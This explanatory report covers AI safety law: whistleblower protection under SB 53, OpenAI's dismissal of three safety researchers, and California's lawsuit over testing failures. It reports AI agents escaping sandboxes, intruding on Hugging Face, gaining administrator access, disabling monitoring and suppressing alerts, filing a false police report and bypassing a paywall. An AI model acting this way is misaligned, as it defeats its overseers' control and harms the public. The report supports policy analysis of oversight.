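SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting or use contracts to silence them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause for her belief, even if she turns out to be wrong.

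Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee every month what they have done about her report, and inform their directors every quarter. If she sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons.

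The protection is also limited to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or a product engineer who sees an ignored alarm is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law may help the engineer if she reports a breach of the law. The danger has to be very large, too. An employee who had complained in June about OpenAI's agents reaching the internet would have had to argue that she reasonably foresaw a catastrophe, or that OpenAI was violating SB 53.

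The law also protects her only if she reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

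OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, from Financial Express, reproduces a longer statement of 9 October, in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

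Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

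Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, as reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

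*OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (Geo News, 2026) reports that all three researchers denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model. Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the three employees mishandled, who received it, or whether all three did the same thing. OpenAI has not identified the policy they broke or described the additional breach of trust. It is also unclear whether the company tolerated similar conduct by other employees, which would be evidence about its motive.

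The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have passed on a document that he had to withhold under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also said that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, which implies that it thought this was something worse. As thezvi acknowledges, an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish details about people it has dismissed, but privacy can't explain why OpenAI, by Korbak's account, didn't give him the details either.

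SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers' contact with METR, because METR is not among the recipients the law lists. It is more likely to protect Korbak's internal warnings. If he had warned his superiors of a danger serious enough to qualify under the law, and could show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. A lawsuit would also let his lawyers demand the records of OpenAI's investigation, which neither the press nor an evaluator can do.

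Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. They know that the company dismissed its main contact for METR, but they don't know what he did wrong, so cautious employees will tend to say as little as possible. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

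They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. This did not happen, but according to thezvi, all three researchers think OpenAI's November agreements with METR and the other evaluators make it easy for the company to hide things.

### A promise with no legal force

When a breach comes to light, the consequences depend on the kind of promise the company made. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, carries the weakest consequences. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise them. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

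A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and might annoy a government that buys its products. The damage could be substantial while the public is paying attention, but it depends on politics. An administration that wanted the company's help with a military project might choose not to complain.

The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord, though Altman had already promised, two weeks before signing it, to admit evaluators.

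### When a safety promise becomes a consumer-protection case

Even when a company makes a promise voluntarily, it can break the law by misleading people about whether it keeps that promise. Most American states have a statute against deceptive business practices, and several have used theirs against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General sued the company and Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In August 2026 Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

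California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its main operating company in San Francisco. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of the state's claims (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

The state's first claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A fraudulent practice is easier to prove under this law than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the statement.

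The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents once gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If a court accepts the state's theory, a company could be liable for breaking a safety promise that no statute required it to make.

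OpenAI could argue that descriptions of its research are not advertising, and that nobody subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its test environments. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2002, in a case accusing Nike of misleading the public about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that a company's statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, even when made as part of a public debate. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no trial established whether its statements were false.

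The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that unreasonably harms a whole community. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who uses the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. Public nuisance cases in California have had mixed results. Three companies that had sold or promoted lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but in 2021 a judge ruled against several local governments that had sued makers of opioid painkillers. Applying public nuisance law to experiments inside an AI company is new.

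OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since the intrusion. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaviour.

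If other developers had similar accidents despite reasonable precautions, that may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim. It would help less against the claim about misleading statements, because a company that promises constant oversight does so by choice. Improvements made after July do not show that earlier statements were true, though they could persuade a judge that OpenAI needs fewer orders now.

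A few days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, alleges, among other incidents, that AI agents submitted a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

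### What California could win

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalty would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company that was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the court counted every misleading message that reached the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations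 at $1,250 each.

A court order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than either sum. The order could, for example, require the company to monitor every test that involves hacking and to stop any test when an agent reaches the internet. OpenAI already promises something close to this, but it can change its own policy at will. Only the court could relax an order, and disobeying the order would be contempt of court.

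The investigation has also helped to detect problems. OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents, which according to NPR is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

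California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times. SB 53 may give an OpenAI safety researcher who responds protection that she would not have if she told METR the same thing.

### Duties written into statute

Consumer-protection law penalises a company for misleading the public but does not usually require it to say anything about safety. The law is therefore hard to use against a developer that has made no safety promises. Frontier AI statutes close part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to make and publish certain commitments.

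| Law | Whom the developer must let in | What it must publish | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, including any use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
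| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office, on request; outside evaluators in most cases, for companies that sign the code | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to reduce risk | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and Google DeepMind. But the company still writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

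The law's duty to report incidents is also limited. A developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public, within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident." According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the intrusion at Hugging Face did not qualify because it injured no one, caused no catastrophic harm, and began in a safety evaluation.

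Lawyers could dispute part of this reading. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Still, the law defines incidents too narrowly if experts are unsure whether the best-known AI accident of the year had to be reported. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but thinks there is more work to do.

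The European rules give outsiders more access. The AI Office can ask for documents and test a model itself, and a developer that signs the code of practice normally has to use independent evaluators. The developer is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

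European fines are also large enough to affect a big company's decisions. If the developer described at the start, which could gain $330 million by breaking a promise, had an annual turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. Assuming the breach violated the Act and the regulator imposed the full fine, breaking the promise would be unprofitable if the chance of detection were above 22 per cent. A single SB 53 penalty of $1 million would not make it unprofitable even if detection were certain. The deterrent effect of American penalties therefore depends heavily on the number of violations, and on the publicity and further lawsuits that follow.

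Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. A yearly audit would make it harder for a company to publish a framework and quietly ignore it. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor who comes once a year might find a breach only after the company has released several more models. How well audits work also depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat showed.

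California has taken a different approach in two bills the governor has signed. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. A register can show customers and officials who does this work, but a developer also needs a reason to give auditors access.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act includes a form of government licensing for evaluators. It is still a bill, so it imposes no duties or penalties. If Congress passed it, licensing would help the public most when combined with an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, because companies then couldn't decline to hire a licensed evaluator.

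### Whether legal duties make companies disclose less

Companies often argue that legal duties discourage openness. If a developer can be sued over what it publishes, its lawyers will cut every definite statement, and its engineers will avoid writing down their doubts. After an accident, the company will investigate through its lawyers so that it can claim legal privilege over the findings.

California's lawsuit gives this argument some support, because the state used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In early October the company reported that agents working internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both in the complaint, according to the Associated Press.

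The threat of a lawsuit reduced Nike's openness for a few years but did not end it. After the ruling in 2002, the company held back its next social responsibility report and limited what it said publicly about its factories. It began publishing again in 2005, and the new report named more than 700 factories that made its products, which it had never done before.

The argument is strongest against laws that punish misleading statements but don't require companies to disclose anything, since silence is then the safest choice. The argument is much weaker against a specific duty to disclose, because a company that must report every loss of control within 15 days can't avoid liability by saying nothing.

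A company may hide an incident if it thinks nobody will find out. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer hides it, there is a 20 per cent chance of discovery, which would cost $200 million. Hiding the incident therefore costs $40 million on average, $10 million less than reporting it. Lawmakers can change this by raising the cost of discovered concealment to $300 million, which makes hiding cost $60 million on average, or by reducing the cost of reporting to less than $40 million.

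American aviation uses the second method. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a good reason to report, so the system receives many reports that no inspector could have obtained.

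SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can tell the state about a failure without immediately telling its customers and competitors. A further rule could stop the state from seeking penalties for an incident that a company reports on time, unless the company was reckless or had misled the public. Victims could still sue. The protection should not extend to a company that hides an incident or punishes the employee who reports it.
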